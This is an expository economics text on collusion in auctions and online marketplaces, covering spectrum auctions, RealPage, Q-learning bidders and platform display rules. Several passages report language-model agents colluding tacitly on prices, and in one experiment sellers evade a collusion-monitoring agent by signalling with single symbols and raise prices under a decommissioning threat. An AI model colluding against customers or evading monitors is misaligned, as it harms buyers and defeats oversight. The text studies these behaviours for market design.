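Bidders in 2008 could only guess whom they were outbidding, so many of that year's 275 apparent retaliations must have been coincidences. Many of the 317 in 2006 probably were too, so the strict count is the better guide. Even that count compares just two auctions, with different licences and different bidders, and Bajari and Yeo present it as description rather than proof.

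Revenue is even weaker evidence. The 2008 licences sold for more than twice the 2006 price per unit of bandwidth per person covered, but their frequencies carry further and pass through walls better, so they were worth more anyway.

Anonymity also has drawbacks for honest bidders. MetroPCS argued that small firms need to know who else is bidding, because a well-known rival's interest reassures their lenders that a licence is worth the price. Cramton, who had documented the signalling, wrote to the FCC on behalf of AT&T that anonymous bidding would hurt efficiency. AT&T was one of the six bidders that he and Schwartz had identified as regular signallers.

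### Publishing prices in ordinary markets

In 1993, Denmark's competition authority tried the opposite policy and began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Until then, firms had given customers confidential discounts. The authority hoped that customers would use the figures to shop around. Within a year, average prices for the two grades had risen by 15 to 20 percent.

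In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Mollgaard and Overgaard (1997) considered whether a busier construction industry or a shortage of capacity could explain the increase. They found neither explanation plausible and concluded that publication had softened competition. Stigler's argument predicts this result, because a confidential discount is a form of cheating that rivals can't see. Concrete also suits collusion because it sets within hours, which limits each customer to a few nearby plants.

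*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a European Commission case against container shipping companies that had been announcing future price increases. The Commission did not fine the companies, but required them to stop publishing intentions that did not bind them. Customers can't rely on a non-binding announcement, so they lose little when it is withheld, whereas competitors can use it to test whether others will follow.

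Online farm auctions in India have features that should make collusion easy. On the government's e-NAM platform, a few registered traders bid against each other day after day, and they can see how much produce arrived and sold over the past week. Das, Sarkar and Jadhav (2026), in *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency*, studied auctions of eight vegetables in two West Bengal markets, where each lot attracted between one and seven bids. They report "code bidding" for seven of the vegetables, meaning that bids cluster around a common level, not that traders hide messages in the digits.

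Their evidence for it is weak. They infer coordination from second-highest bids that tend to fall below the average bid on the same lots. But when a lot has only two bids, the second-highest is the lower one and must fall below the average. On one lot of bitter gourd, for example, the bids were 3,400 and 3,500 rupees, so the average was 3,450. Lots averaged between two and three bids, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could arise without any coordination. They attribute the one exception, pointed gourd, to livelier competition, yet it had the fewest bids per lot in their sample. The study identifies a market where one would expect collusion, but it doesn't show whether traders colluded. It also doesn't show whether hiding the supply figures would help, because it has no comparison with a market that disclosed less.

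### Colluding with little information

Cartels can work with little information. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004), in *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions*, consider bidders who meet in repeated auctions, never communicate, and learn only who won each time. The simplest scheme is to take turns. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is no reserve price. If they compete, they gain an average of 0.33 between them per auction. If they take turns buying at a price of zero, they gain 0.50, even though the item often goes to the bidder who values it less. They would gain 0.67 if the item always went, still at a price of zero, to the bidder who values it more.

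Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn prove that patient bidders can do better than taking turns, but can't reach the full gain from collusion. For instance, a bidder who badly wants an item can be allowed to win out of turn and then hold back in later auctions. Bidders need only the names of past winners to keep track of this. The FCC's rule hides names only until bidding closes, so it protects a single auction much better than a series of auctions among the same firms.

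Secrecy can even help a cartel. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Sugaya and Wolitzky note that several real cartels deliberately kept members' sales and prices private from one another. Information about a rival helps a firm catch cheating, but also helps it cheat more profitably. Suppose two firms have agreed to stay out of each other's home markets, and the price in each market is either 100 or 40, with equal probability. Costs are zero and each market has one customer. A firm that can see its rival's price undercuts it by 1 and earns 99 or 39, or 69 on average. A firm that can't see the price does best by charging 99, which wins the customer only half the time and earns 49.5 on average. The rival notices a lost customer in either case, so privacy makes cheating less tempting without making it harder to detect.

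This argument depends on firms being able to detect cheating without seeing each other's prices, as they can when each has its own territory. It applies much less well to two mobile carriers bidding for the same licence. Software agents also respond to information in different ways. Some learning programs bid more competitively when told what bid would have won, but Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to data weakened collusion among language models. Whether to withhold information depends on what the colluding firms would use it for.

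### RealPage and rivals' private data

RealPage is an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave the software confidential data on rents and leases, and that it used the pooled data to recommend prices to all of them. Unlike the bidders in the spectrum auctions, the landlords did not need to see each other's figures, because one program received them all.

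On 24 November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement, which needed a federal court's approval to become a final judgment. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and agreed to no financial penalty. Its main terms concern data:

| Subject | Term of the proposed settlement |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents | The software may not use competitors' confidential data |
| Training the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old |
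| Geographic detail | Models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state |
| Collecting data | RealPage must stop surveying landlords for competitively sensitive information |
| Monitoring | RealPage must accept a monitor appointed by the court |

The age limit would do little by itself to stop firms from policing one another. If rivals discover a price cut only after $L$ periods, and then compete permanently, the patience condition in the logit market becomes $\delta^L \geq 0.39$. For a firm that gives next year's profit a weight of 0.95, undercutting would be profitable only if the delay exceeded about eighteen years. The ban on using competitors' confidential data in live recommendations is likely to matter more, because it prevents the software from adjusting one landlord's rent in response to leases just signed in the building next door. The geographic limit supports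 this ban, since a landlord competes with nearby buildings and statewide data provide little information about any one of them.

The settlement also requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned the prices of competing users. Its other terms restrict the data the algorithm can use but not how it calculates prices from that data. This makes compliance easier to check, because a monitor can establish which data went into a model more readily than why the model chose a price. However, the settlement would not have affected the language models in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, which kept prices high without any confidential data. The only information they had about a rival was its price, and a regulator can't hide posted retail prices from competitors without also hiding them from customers.

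## First-price and second-price auctions when the bidders are algorithms

Retail prices have to be public, but an auctioneer decides what the winner pays and what the bidders learn afterwards. For software bidders, these decisions matter most in online advertising. Websites sell the space on a page in the fraction of a second before it loads, so advertisers use programs to bid. In 2019 Google switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price, and at the same time began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won.

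Robinson's argument about bidding rings favours the first-price format, because a ring's members are more tempted to break their agreement in a first-price auction. Experiments with programs that learn by trial and error have instead favoured the second-price format.

### Two learners and one item

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studied both of Google's changes in a very simple setting. Two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. Bids range from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and ties are broken at random. Each program keeps no record of earlier auctions, so it stores only nineteen estimates, one for each possible bid. After each auction, it updates only the estimate for the bid it made. It occasionally tries a bid at random, and its discount factor is 0.99.

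In a single auction of either format, both bidders bid 0.95 in the competitive outcome. The theory of repeated games predicts only small differences between the formats, except when bidders take turns winning, which is easier to sustain in a second-price auction for the reason Robinson gave. Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas imply that turn-taking can last with patience as low as 0.03 in the second-price auction, but needs patience of about 0.63 in the first-price auction.

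Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. Bidders in the second-price auctions ended up bidding 0.95. Those in the first-price auctions ended up bidding much less, with bids that varied widely between runs, and the seller received an average of 0.24. A million auctions is a more realistic training period for algorithms bidding on ads than for a shop setting prices. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the New York Times website sells over 25 million ad impressions a day, though any one advertiser wants only some of them.

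### Why first-price bids come back down

Suppose both programs are bidding 0.30, and one of them tries something higher. Its profit depends on the format:

| Own bid, when the rival bids 0.30 | Profit in a first-price auction | Profit in a second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (a tie, won half the time) | 0.35 on average | 0.35 on average |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

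In the first-price auction, the program learns that the best bid is 0.35, one increment above its rival's bid. The rival now loses every time, so its estimate for 0.30 falls and it starts trying other bids. If it also settles on 0.35, each program earns 0.325 per auction, less than the 0.35 each earned when both bid 0.30. Their estimates for 0.35 then fall, both try other bids again, and they may by chance return to 0.30 or lower together. The cycle can repeat indefinitely, but the bids stay low.

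In the second-price auction, every bid above 0.30 earns the same 0.70, so the winner has no incentive to go back towards 0.35. When the loser catches up, the two are likely to meet at a much higher bid. They then stay there, because if one of two programs bidding 0.95 experiments with a low bid, the other pays only that low bid and gains nothing by lowering its own.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others and found evidence against each. The first was that a second-price auction is easier to learn, since bidding one's value is never a mistake. They tried auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. With any weight on the winner's own bid, bidding one's value is no longer always best, yet the programs still competed when that weight was small, and low bids became common only gradually as it grew. The second was that fewer of the possible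 higher bids are profitable in a first-price auction, so programs may fail to find one. Limiting the programs' trial bids to one increment up or down removed this difference between the formats but hardly changed the results. The third was that second-price bidders never discover low bids, but when both programs started at 0.40, the second-price pair still climbed to the competitive bid.

Finally, they biased the programs' experimentation towards low bids, and bids in the second-price auction also tended to end below the competitive level. This supports their explanation by showing that such a bias can keep bids low, but it doesn't rule out other causes in the first-price auction.

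These programs cannot punish each other, because they do not remember each other's past bids. In Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiments, removing memory brought prices close to the competitive level, but here bids stay low even without memory. The bidders still gain jointly at the seller's expense, so the result fits a broad definition of tacit collusion. However, a rule that works by weakening punishments, or by hiding the identity of whoever undercut, would not work here.

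### Revealing the lowest winning bid

If a program knows the lowest bid that would have won, it can calculate what each of its nineteen possible bids would have earned. Banchio and Skrzypacz let the programs use this calculation to update their estimates for all nineteen bids after every first-price auction. In 500 runs, the bids rose almost to the competitive level. They tended to stop at 0.90 because bidders who share the item at that price each earn 0.05 on average, the same as a bidder would earn by winning every time at 0.95.

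The extra information removes the programs' reason to return to a lower bid. Once both bid 0.35, each can calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have lost, so it lowers its estimate of what 0.30 would earn. Otherwise, that estimate would stay at the level set when 0.30 earned more.

Disclosing the lowest bid that would have won works here only because of how these programs use the information, which the auctioneer can't control. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosure could backfire with programs that remember recent bids, since these could use the information to take turns winning.

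They also tried a reserve price and additional bidders. A reserve of 0.20 ruled out the lowest bids but otherwise changed the pattern little and did not restore competition. It even helped the programs coordinate, because they could sit out an auction by bidding below the reserve. In a separate test, adding negative bids, which also let the programs sit out, led them to settle on 0.05 more often.

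With a third Q-learning bidder, low first-price bids were harder to sustain at a patience of 0.99, but they returned at 0.999. In another variation, two programs faced an outsider that bid at random between 0 and 1. The programs mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, although 0.50 would have maximised their joint profit. If the outsider pays its own bid when it wins, the seller's expected revenue is $(1+b^2)/2$ when both programs bid $b$. At these bids, that is about 0.7, nearly three times what the seller received without the outsider. In all these variations, second-price bidders stayed at the competitive bid.

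### When better information lowers revenue

Search engines sell several advertising slots at once, usually through a generalised second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top slot and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the next bidder gets the second slot and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, simulated such auctions where advertisers value clicks differently and their bidding programs remember everyone's previous bid.

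The experiments compared Q-learning programs that started with rough estimates to programs that started with better-informed estimates. They also tested neural networks that calculate what each possible bid would have earned against the rivals' bids. Google's disclosure might help programs that make this kind of calculation. The table shows the seller's average revenue, with the equilibrium that economists usually use for these auctions as the benchmark.

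| Auction | Benchmark | Q-learning, rough start | Q-learning, informed start | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 1 slot | 2 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 2.07 |
| 3 bidders, 2 slots | 10 | 9.15 | 8.99 | 10.46 |
| 4 bidders, 3 slots | 390 | 403.6 | 370.3 | 344.3 |
| 5 bidders, 4 slots | 96 | 98.1 | 89.7 | 90.8 |

Better starting information lowered the seller's revenue by 8 to 9 percent in the two larger auctions but made little difference in the two smaller ones, where the neural networks paid more than the Q-learning programs.

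The lower revenue need not mean collusion. In the larger auctions, every run with informed Q-learning programs ended in a Nash equilibrium of the single auction, which is a competitive outcome. From a rough start, only 55 percent of the four-bidder runs and 87.5 percent of the five-bidder runs did. Generalised second-price auctions have many such equilibria, and in some of them advertisers pay less than in the benchmark. With better information, the auctions also ranked advertisers correctly by value more often. The seller seems to have lost money mainly because advertisers stopped making expensive mistakes.

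The second-price format's good record has an exception in the smallest auction in the table. With one slot, the generalised auction is an ordinary second-price auction, yet revenue under Q-learning was 35 percent below the benchmark. The two advertisers valued a click at 2 and 1, and the weaker one bid 0.65 on average. It would have lost even if it had bid its full value of 1, so it had no reason to bid that much, but its bid set the price. This problem could not have arisen in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiments, because their bidders had equal values and a loser could always gain by bidding more.

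A later paper by Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, varies what the algorithms can learn about rivals' bids. It finds that less detailed data gives the auctioneer substantially and persistently higher revenue, so a platform that decides what to disclose has a financial reason to disclose less. *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*, by Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues (2025), adds that platforms would rather sell advertisers a bidding service than the data. It also finds that platforms can use their superior information to raise revenue, to the detriment of independent advertisers.

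### Programs that pace a budget

Many advertisers use pacing programs instead of anything like Q-learning. The advertiser sets a daily budget, and the program bids a fraction of what each advertising slot is worth to the advertiser. It lowers the fraction if it is spending too fast and raises it if it is spending too slowly. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) compares two kinds of pacing programs with Q-learning and with two "contextual bandits", LinUCB and Thompson sampling. A contextual bandit estimates each bid's payoff in the circumstances it can observe, and deliberately tries bids whose payoff is uncertain.

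Rawat varied many features of the auctions at once and measured how much each affected revenue:

| Bidding program | First-price revenue relative to second-price | Gain from four bidders instead of two, as a share of average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | +0.8% (not significant) | 21% |
| Q-learning, varying values | −11.0% | 24% |
| LinUCB | −19.0% | 57% |
| Thompson sampling | −8.7% | 21% |
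| Pacing, multiplicative adjustment | +9.0% | 54% |
| Pacing, proportional-integral control | +28.7% | 37% |

Second-price auctions raised more revenue from most of the learning programs, while first-price auctions raised more from both kinds of pacing program. In every row, adding two bidders changed revenue more than switching the format did. For pacing programs, the budget had an even larger effect. Quadrupling tight budgets raised revenue by 94 percent of its average with the multiplicative method and by 72 percent with the other pacing method.

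Rawat deliberately does not explain what happens inside the programs, but a plausible cause of the reversal is that a pacing program bids a fraction of its value instead of searching for the lowest bid that wins. In a first-price auction, the winner pays that bid in full, while in a second-price auction it pays only the runner-up's bid. When budgets are tight, the programs soon reach their spending limits in either format. This fits Rawat's finding that with proportional-integral control, the advantage of the first-price auction came mostly from the runs with large budgets.

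Higher revenue from pacing programs does not always indicate healthy competition. Some of Rawat's programs were designed to win as much value as their budgets allowed rather than to maximise profit. With four such bidders, bids could exceed 1.5 times the item's value.

The first row of the table conflicts with Banchio and Skrzypacz's result, because it covers Q-learning with fixed values, as their experiment did, but shows almost no difference between formats. The row averages over many settings, including programs with no patience and auctions with four bidders, but the two-bidder auctions do not match their result either. Rawat's coefficients imply that the first-price format brought in about 0.06 more than the second-price format with two bidders, and about 0.05 less with four. In first-price auctions, updating the estimates for all bids after each auction was associated with revenue about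 0.03 lower, whereas in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment it had restored competition.

Several differences could explain this. Rawat's programs chose among eleven bids rather than nineteen, ran for 100,000 auctions rather than a million, and experimented far more at the start. Banchio and Skrzypacz checked their result against several changes to their design, so it is probably not an accident of one setting, but it seems to depend on conditions that a seller could not count on.

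### Language models as bidders

Fish and colleagues' study of language models included a first-price auction modelled closely on the one with Q-learning programs. Two GPT-4 agents placed the same value on an item and bid for it over 300 periods. After each auction, they learned the lowest bid that would have won. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 12 times with each of two sets of instructions, which differed only in one reminder. In one set, the reminder was that lower bids mean lower payments, and in the other, it was that higher bids win more often.

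With the reminder about payments, each bidder's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value, so the seller received about 77 percent of the value. With the reminder about winning, each bidder's average profit was 0.6 percent and the seller received almost 99 percent. Both reminders are true, and both sets of instructions told the bidders to maximize long-run profit. Changing one sentence in the bidders' private instructions therefore reduced the seller's revenue by more than a fifth.

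The disclosure that restored competition among Q-learning programs did not prevent this. It may still have helped, because the agents bid far higher than the uninformed Q-learning programs had, but Fish and colleagues did not run the auction without the disclosure. They also did not test a second-price auction, and their later test of GPT-5.2 covered only pricing.

Tolety (2025), in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, studied language models bidding in repeated Dutch auctions, in which a platform raises the payout it offers until a bidder accepts. The bidders could not communicate, but they colluded by holding out for a higher payout than competition would give them. Some models did this by accepting at the same obvious moment, while others timed their acceptance according to the incentives in Tolety's theoretical model.

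Tolety derives a threshold for when such collusion can last. The grim-trigger condition gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose $n$ bidders wait for the best payout and share the resulting profit equally over time. A bidder that accepts slightly early takes nearly all the profit from one auction, and competition then eliminates profits for good. Waiting is worthwhile only if

$$\delta \geq 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

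This requires patience of 0.5 with two bidders, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. In Tolety's simulations, the models likewise earned better-than-competitive payouts in small auctions and went back to competing as the number of bidders grew. But a bidder with patience of 0.95 would meet all three thresholds, so larger auctions may also be more competitive because it is hard to get many bidders to wait for the same moment. Tolety concludes that changing the structure of the market can work better than limiting the models' capabilities.

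In a double auction, buyers bid against each other and so do sellers. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, set up a market with five buyers and five sellers, all of them language models. Each seller had a cost of \$80 per lot of metal, and each buyer valued a lot at \$100. The researchers ran ten 30-round sessions with a message channel among the sellers and ten without.

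Sellers that could message each other showed more signs of coordination in their private reasoning, and their asking prices were higher and moved closer together. The average trade price was \$90.52 with messages and \$87.71 without, a small difference with overlapping margins of error. Agrawal and colleagues treat \$90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from \$80 to \$100 balances supply and demand, so \$90.52 is not by itself evidence of collusion.

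The sellers did not profit from their coordination either. Together they earned an average of \$451 with messages and \$613 without, though these margins of error also overlap. Dividing profit by the margin on each sale suggests that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots with messages and 79 without. Unlike the customers in the logit market, these buyers could hold out for a lower price.

Supervising the messages had a clearer effect. In one version, the sellers' instructions warned that colluding would cost them their licences, and a monitoring agent limited everyone to five characters per message if it found strong signs of collusion. The average price fell to \$86.24, although some sellers kept signalling with single symbols such as a downward arrow. An auctioneer that controls the message channel still does not control what the sellers' owners tell them. In another version, a message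 from the chief executive threatened to decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy margins. The price rose to \$96.26 with the threat alone and \$96.16 with both the threat and the supervision.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether auction formats that are hard for people are also hard for language models. It measured how far bids were from the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. Human bidders in past experiments missed by about 25 percent in first-price auctions and 6 percent in second-price auctions, while GPT-4o missed by 28 and 9 percent. When five formats were ranked by the size of these errors, GPT-4o's ranking matched the human one on eight of the ten pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave broadly similar rankings, but the small model Llama-3-8B reversed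 the human order. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes in both first-price and second-price auctions.

When GPT-4o erred, it mostly bid above the theoretical level in first-price auctions and below it in second-price auctions. A seller facing such bidders might therefore earn more with the first-price format, the opposite of what the Q-learning experiments suggest. However, Shah and colleagues mainly studied single auctions, so their results concern how well models understand the rules rather than whether they would learn to keep bids low together.

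### Setting the rules without knowing the bidders

If any of Rawat's six programs might be bidding, the two formats carry nearly equal risks for the seller. The worst case under second-price rules is pacing by proportional-integral control, where the seller receives 22 percent less than under first-price rules, and the worst case under first-price rules is LinUCB, where it receives 19 percent less than under second-price rules. The Q-learning programs of Banchio and Skrzypacz would cost a first-price seller 75 percent, which is a reason to prefer second-price when simple learning programs are likely. If the bidders might form a ring that can communicate, that is a reason to prefer first-price.

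The seller may not be able to tell from past bids which case it is in. Rawat points out that programs pacing a tight budget produce low bids that look like collusion. A seller that responded by switching from first-price to second-price, as the Q-learning results would suggest, could lose even more revenue. Large advertising platforms are better placed than most sellers to tell the cases apart, since they supply some of the bidding programs. But Rawat tested each kind of program separately, and a real auction may contain several at once.

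The comparison also depends on the period measured. For Q-learning with varying values, Rawat found that the 11 percent disadvantage of first-price auctions appeared only after the programs had settled. Over the whole run, including the learning period, the two formats were statistically indistinguishable. If advertisers often replace or retrain their programs, the seller may earn only a small part of its revenue after the programs settle.

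Reserve prices also had mixed effects on revenue. In Rawat's Q-learning auctions with fixed values, a reserve of 0.5 raised average revenue by about 6 percent. With Thompson sampling, a reserve of 0.3 lowered it by about 19 percent, although under standard auction theory a modest reserve should help. To decide whether to disclose information to the bidding programs, the seller would need to know whether they can learn from it and whether their current bids are too low or too high.

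Attracting more bidders is a safer choice, since it raised revenue with all six of Rawat's programs and made Tolety's language models compete. It has limits, as the three very patient Q-learning programs showed. Adding advertisers also does not always add independent bidders, because many advertisers hire agencies to bid for them. In Decarolis and colleagues' simulated search auctions, the seller earned less when one agency bid for several advertisers than when each advertiser bid separately.

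## A marketplace that ranks sellers by price

In many online markets, sellers post prices on a platform such as Amazon or Booking instead of bidding in an auction, and the platform decides which offers buyers see. The platform doesn't set the sellers' prices, but it can keep customers away from a seller that charges too much, which no single shopper can do.

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies two rules a marketplace can use against collusion. Price-directed prominence shows buyers only the cheapest sellers. The dynamic version also protects a seller that has cut its price from losing its place later.

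### Showing only the cheapest

The first rule works well if the sellers compete. A hidden seller sells nothing, so sellers undercut one another for the places on display until the price reaches cost. Buyers pay less but have fewer products to choose from. In the logit market with two sellers, hiding one of two equally priced products hurts buyers as much as raising both prices by 0.25 × ln 2, or about 0.17. The rule lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1, so buyers are still much better off. Johnson and colleagues prove that in markets with more sellers, buyers gain whenever the platform shows more than about 37 percent of the sellers.

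If the sellers collude, the rule has two opposite effects on the patience condition. Suppose the platform shows only the cheaper of two sellers and breaks ties at random. Their best collusive price is then 1.80, and each earns an average of 27.6 per period. A seller that undercuts slightly gets every customer and earns 55.2, so the temptation to undercut rises from 7.42 to 27.6. But the punishment also becomes harsher, because sellers that fall back to competing now earn nothing instead of 22.29. The patience threshold therefore rises only from 0.39 to 0.50, whereas it would have risen to 0.84 if the punishment had stayed the same.

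With $n$ sellers and one place on display, sellers need patience of at least $1-1/n$ to keep colluding, the same threshold as for bidders in a Dutch auction who wait for the best payout. Up to twenty sellers with patience of 0.95 could therefore keep colluding. Buyers would then be worse off than without the rule, because the collusive price of two sellers falls by only 0.12 (from 1.925 to 1.80), less than the 0.17 that buyers lose from reduced variety. Johnson and colleagues prove that the rule always harms buyers if full collusion survives it, however many sellers the platform shows.

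### Protecting a seller that has cut its price

Under the dynamic rule, the marketplace shows a single seller, initially the cheapest. That seller keeps its place as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. A rival that wants to punish it for a price cut therefore has to charge much less.

This changes the profit a seller earns after it has undercut, which is the last profit in the patience condition. Suppose the margin is 0.30 and nobody charges less than the cost of 1. A seller that has undercut can then lower its price to 1.30 and stay on display permanently, whatever its rival does. It earns 28.3 per period at that price, more than the 27.6 it would earn by colluding.

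| Display rule | Profit while colluding | Profit when undercutting | Lowest profit afterwards | Patience threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 33.75 | 41.17 | 22.29 | 0.39 |
| Cheapest seller only | 27.6 | 55.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Dynamic, margin 0.10 | 27.6 | 55.2 | 9.7 | 0.61 |
| Dynamic, margin 0.20 | 27.6 | 55.2 | 19.2 | 0.77 |
| Dynamic, margin 0.30 | 27.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 | None below 1 |

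With the largest margin, even an almost infinitely patient seller would rather undercut than collude. This is true of both sellers, and no split of the collusive profit can satisfy them both. Johnson and colleagues prove that with a large enough margin, the price falls to cost.

The margin also protects the displayed seller from newcomers that are only slightly more efficient. The supplement to the 2023 article considers a version in which the platform occasionally suspends the protection at random, and shows that prices still fall to cost if the suspensions are rare and the margin is large. It is harder to restore variety. The supplement proves that the dynamic rule can work with $k$ sellers on display out of $n$ if

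$$k(k-1)\,e^{a/\mu} < n-k,$$

where $a$ is the products' quality and $\mu$ measures how different they seem to buyers. With the logit market's values of 2 and 0.25, showing just two sellers would require almost 6,000 sellers in the market. The rule might work with fewer, but the proof does not cover that case.

### How Q-learning sellers responded

Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on Q-learning programs with patience of 0.95, much like those Calvano and colleagues used. They varied the share of buyers to whom the platform applied the rule, while the other buyers saw every seller, and ran each setting 1,000 times. The 2020 version of the paper gives these results for two sellers. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

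| Market | Price without a rule | Cheapest seller only | Dynamic rule, margin 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logit market ($\mu$ = 0.25) | 1.68 | Price −7%, consumer surplus −7% | Price −18%, consumer surplus +25% |
| More similar products ($\mu$ = 0.05) | 1.74 | Price −8%, consumer surplus +35% | Price −15%, consumer surplus +75% |

The figures for the simpler rule apply when it covers all buyers. Those for the dynamic rule use the share of buyers that gave the best result, which was 96 percent in the first market and 99 percent in the second.

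The two markets differ because of how much buyers lose when a product is hidden. In the standard market, they lose 0.17, and the simpler rule lowered the price by only about 0.12, too little to make up for that loss. When the products are more similar, buyers lose only about 0.03, and the price fell by 0.14.

The results also depended on how the programs learned. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with each rule covering 70 percent of buyers. In the standard market, the simpler rule benefited buyers in 13 percent of the combinations and the dynamic rule in 68 percent. With three sellers, the simpler rule never benefited buyers, while the dynamic rule did in 98 percent of the combinations.

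In theory, a margin of 0.30 should have brought the price down to 1, but in the standard market it stopped near 1.38. One reason is that a hidden seller's profit changes little even when its price changes a lot, so a program that learns from profit gets little guidance on how far to cut. When the dynamic rule covered every buyer, the price jumped back up. Raising the margin beyond a certain point also reduced the benefit, though in theory it should do no harm. Another reason is that the programs could not see which of them held the protected place. When the researchers showed them this, the best gain in consumer surplus doubled to 50 percent. They therefore suggest that platforms tell sellers how the rule works.

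Sellers' patience mattered more than the theory implies. The dynamic rule could benefit buyers at every patience level tested up to 0.98, but not at 0.99, whatever share of buyers it covered. A firm that changes its price every few minutes has per-period patience far above 0.99, so the theoretical result for very patient sellers is not a reliable guide to what learning programs will do.

### A display rule that the platform learns

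*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) avoids the loss of variety by using a price limit instead of a ranking. The platform shows every seller whose price is at or below the limit. A limit just above cost forces all sellers to charge almost exactly their cost. But as with a maximum price in procurement, nobody can sell at a profit if the platform underestimates that cost.

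The platform in their simulations finds its limit by reinforcement learning, trying different rules and favouring those that earn a higher reward, which here is consumer surplus. This is difficult because Q-learning sellers need time to respond to a new rule, so its immediate effect does not reliably predict its eventual effect. When the platform and the sellers simply learned at the same time, the platform did no better than with Johnson and colleagues' dynamic rule.

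Brero and colleagues therefore gave each candidate rule time to take effect. The platform committed to a rule, and two Q-learning sellers began exploring again and adapted to it for 50,000 periods, during which the platform received no reward. The sellers then stopped learning, and the platform's reward was the consumer surplus from the next 30 periods. The platform went through about a thousand of these rounds.

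By the end of training, the platform displayed both sellers, and both charged the lowest profitable price of the five they could choose from. That price was about 1.24, well below the competitive price of 1.47. Consumer surplus was about 0.94 per potential buyer, compared with 0.72 at the competitive price. The method worked equally well when the platform could see the sellers' prices but not their internal estimates.

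The learned rules also outperformed both of Johnson and colleagues' rules in the same simulation. However, showing only the cheapest seller benefited buyers here, whereas Johnson and colleagues found that it harmed them in the standard market. This may be because sellers here had five prices to choose from instead of fifteen. If so, it's unclear how much of the learned rules' advantage would remain with more prices.

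Brero and colleagues then tested the rules on sellers with costs of 1.38 and 1.67, after training only with sellers whose cost was 1. A single fixed limit left buyers with no surplus. A limit that varied with the prices on offer did much better if the sellers had sometimes quoted random prices during the reward periods. The best version used random prices 40 percent of the time. It let sellers with higher costs appear and still kept prices down when the cost was 1, though not as effectively as a rule trained for that cost alone.

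Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because two colluding sellers with low costs can quote the same prices as two honest sellers with high costs. A platform that sees only current prices cannot tell these pairs apart, so Brero and colleagues suggest giving it a memory of past prices. The unfamiliar sellers in their test were still Q-learning programs, so the test provides little evidence about sellers that reason differently.

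A platform could hardly train such a rule on its live market, because training took 50 million periods, or about 950 years if sellers change prices every ten minutes. In simulation, training took only 18 hours on one processor core, but a platform that trains its rule this way relies on the simulated sellers resembling the real ones.

### Sellers that run on language models

No published study appears to have tested these display rules on language-model sellers, and the nearest evidence is mixed. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the model tried to signal cooperation through its prices, but the program could not interpret the signals. The model then began undercutting its rival to win customers, and the high prices did not last. A language model may therefore respond quickly to losing sales, which would happen more often under a display rule. It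 can also read a description of the rule instead of discovering it over hundreds of thousands of periods. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, agents charged less when told in their instructions that undercutting sells more.

On the other hand, language models can be good at designing strategies that keep prices high. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) had several models choose a complete pricing algorithm at the start of each of five repeated games. GLM-5, with reasoning switched on, achieved higher prices than any group of human participants or any other model in the experiment. The platform in that test did not rank sellers by price, but a model that can plan an entire strategy might find a way to share the display under the simpler rule, for instance by taking turns at being cheapest. The dynamic rule should be harder to get around, since a seller that wins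 the display can refuse to give it back.

### Whether the platform wants lower prices

A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale earns more when sellers sell more, but one that takes a percentage of revenue may earn less when prices fall. In the standard logit market, a hundred potential customers spend about 147 at the Q-learning sellers' price of 1.68. If the platform shows only one seller, which charges its cost of 1, they spend about 98. The number of sales rises from 88 to 98, but a 15 percent commission brings in 14.7 instead of 22.1.

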